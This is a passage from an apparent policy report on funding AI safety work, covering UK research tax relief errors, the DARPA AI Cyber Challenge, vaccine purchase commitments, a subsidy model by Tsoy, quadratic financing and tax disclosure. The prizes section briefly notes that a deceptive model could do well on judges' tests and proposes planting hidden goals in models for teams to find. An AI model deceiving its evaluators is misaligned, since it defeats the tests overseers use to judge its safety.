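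HMRC, the UK tax authority, had estimated that error and fraud made up 3.6% of the cost of research tax relief. After randomly checking claims by smaller companies for 2020–21, it raised the estimate to 16.7%, or £1.13 billion, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. About half of all claims were wrong in some way. HMRC saw signs of fraud in fewer than a tenth of the claims it checked, so most of the problem was probably carelessness, bad advice or optimism about what counts as research.

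The British figures include all kinds of mistakes, so they don't measure relabelling alone. They do show how badly a tax authority can misjudge its own scheme when it checks only suspicious-looking claims. They also cover a later period than the study by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues. The relief cost £3 billion in 2014–15 and £7.5 billion in 2022–23, according to HMRC. A scheme that worked well when it was smaller may have attracted worse claims as it grew.

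### Prizes and promises to buy

The evidence on prizes is much weaker than the evidence on grants or tax relief, because a large contest usually happens only once and has no natural comparison group. The contest closest to AI safety is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help, and the winning team received $4 million.

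In the final, the systems found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 61%, up from 37% and 25% in the semi-final a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The teams built their systems on general AI models, which improved greatly during the same year. There was no comparison group of similar teams without a prize to compete for, so we cannot tell how much of the progress the contest caused.

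The challenge was also easy to score, since the organisers knew where they had hidden the flaws. Most alignment problems can't be scored this way. A prize for a model that never deceives people would probably go to the team whose model did best on the judges' tests, and a deceptive model might do very well on them. Organisers could instead train models to have a hidden goal and pay teams to discover it. Success would then be clear to judge, though planted goals might be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

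A government can also promise to buy a product that doesn't yet exist. In 2009 five countries and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of childhood pneumonia, for poor countries. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the results in 2020. Manufacturers had developed three vaccines, and more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives.

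Some of the vaccine benefits in those figures would have come without the commitment. Two of the vaccines were already in late development when it began, so it probably did more to expand production than to encourage invention. Kremer, Levin and Snyder found that pneumococcal vaccines spread through poor countries faster than the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. But the vaccines differ in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

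Governments have also helped new industries by being large customers. Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, point out that two American programmes, the Apollo moon landings and the Minuteman missile, used more than 95% of the computer chips made in 1965. They argue that these orders helped manufacturers improve their methods before they entered the much larger commercial market. The history is persuasive, though no one can observe how the industry would have developed without the orders.

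A government has no such influence over AI developers, because private customers and investors pay for most of the industry. It could have more influence in a small market it created, for example by promising $50 million for the first reliable method of verifying what a model was trained on. The vaccine donors could rely on clinical trials to show whether a vaccine worked. A buyer of safety tools would need an equally trusted test, and would have to specify it in the promise before anyone had built the tool.

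### A model of who should receive a subsidy

The closest research to this subject is a theoretical model by Tsoy (2026), which uses no data on real companies. It has one AI supplier and competing business customers, and can be used to work out which of them a government should subsidise.

In the economic model, both the AI supplier and its customers can reduce accidents by collecting more safety data and training on it. The supplier's data helps every customer, but each customer's own data suits its business better. Accidents directly harm only the customers, such as a travel agency that loses reputation when its chatbot gives bad legal advice. The supplier still benefits from preventing them because it can charge more for a safer AI model.

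Suppose each customer wants a total safety level of 100, and the supplier's training provides 40, so the customer adds the other 60. If the government pays the supplier to raise its share to 60, the customer cuts its own to 40 and the total is still 100, so the public has paid for safety work that the customer would have done. A subsidy to the customers works better in this case, because it makes data cheaper for them and might raise the level they want to 115.

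The answer changes if the supplier already provides more safety training than the customers want. When the supplier provides 110, the customers do none of their own, and subsidizing them has no effect. Subsidizing the supplier, however, raises the total directly.

Even a well-aimed subsidy can be expensive. In the model, customers want a safety level of (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the cost of each unit of data, b is how much accidents add to costs, A is how strongly costs affect profits, and β is how quickly accidents fall as data increase. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the risk, and a 25% subsidy raises the amount of data by about 15%.

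A customer that gets no extra safety training from its supplier and spends $100 million on safety work without the subsidy would do $115.5 million of it with the subsidy. The government would pay a quarter of that total, or $28.9 million, for $15.5 million of additional work. Each extra dollar of safety work would cost the public about $1.87, even if no other work were relabelled as safety work. If accidents fell more slowly as data increased, the customer would respond more strongly to the subsidy and the cost per extra dollar would be lower.

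In the model, a government can also require a minimum level of safety or fine companies for accidents. Both measures increase safety work without a subsidy, but they reduce profits, and very strict rules could drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy suggests that a government could recover part of a subsidy to the supplier by taxing the companies that benefit.

The model covers only everyday failures. A travel agency may train its chatbot not to give legal advice, but it won't study whether the underlying AI has hidden goals. Public money for research on hidden goals is unlikely to displace work by the developer's customers, though it could displace work by the developer. The model also assumes that all the customers are alike, that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly, and that AI does not let one customer drive the others out of business. Its most useful implication for tax policy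 is that a credit for developers may have little effect on problems their customers already pay to fix.

Another proposal is meant to direct subsidies towards research that several developers want but none will fund alone. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers a fee based on the risk of disaster and using the money to match their contributions to safety projects. The matching formula, called quadratic financing, adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the result. If four developers each give $1 million to a project, it receives $16 million, of which $12 million comes from the fees. If a single developer gives $4 million, the project receives no matching money.

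The formula rewards research with broad support, and developers must risk their own money to show that support. But it would not help a project that every developer would prefer to avoid, such as research showing that a training method they all use is unsafe. Developers might also agree privately to support each other's favourite projects, which would be easy in such a small industry. Trout recognises that the scheme would need protection against collusion and that the method needs more testing.

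### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

No study seems to have tested whether publishing the names of AI safety funding recipients changes what they do. The closest evidence comes from Norway, which put its citizens' tax information online in 2001. Erlend Bø, Joel Slemrod and Thor Thoresen found that business owners then reported about 3% more income in places where the records had previously been hard to consult.

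Slemrod, with Jeffrey Hoopes and Leslie Robinson, also studied Australia's publication of large companies' tax payments. They found that the private companies on the list then paid slightly more tax. However, some companies took steps to avoid being listed.

These results suggest that a public list of claimants would make some companies a little more careful. The effect could be smaller for a safety credit, because readers can easily see the problem when a profitable company pays no tax, whereas an entry for $35 million of "alignment research" looks respectable whether or not the work was new. The Australian experience also suggests that some developers would give up a small credit to stay off the list, and the public would lose any research the credit might have encouraged.

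Disclosure can affect officials as well. HMRC's random checks gave Parliament a credible figure for incorrect claims for research tax relief, and the National Audit Office qualified its opinion on HMRC's 2024–25 accounts because of such claims. The rate of error and fraud fell from 17.6% for 2021–22 to 9.9% for 2022–23, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025). Publicity can't explain the whole fall, because HMRC set up a special unit against abuse in July 2022, before it published the first results of the random checks. It also doubled its compliance staff and tightened the rules.

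A tax authority could publish a similar error rate for a safety credit without naming any company. But with perhaps a dozen claimants, it would have to check them all, and each developer could probably guess which rivals had made the largest mistakes.
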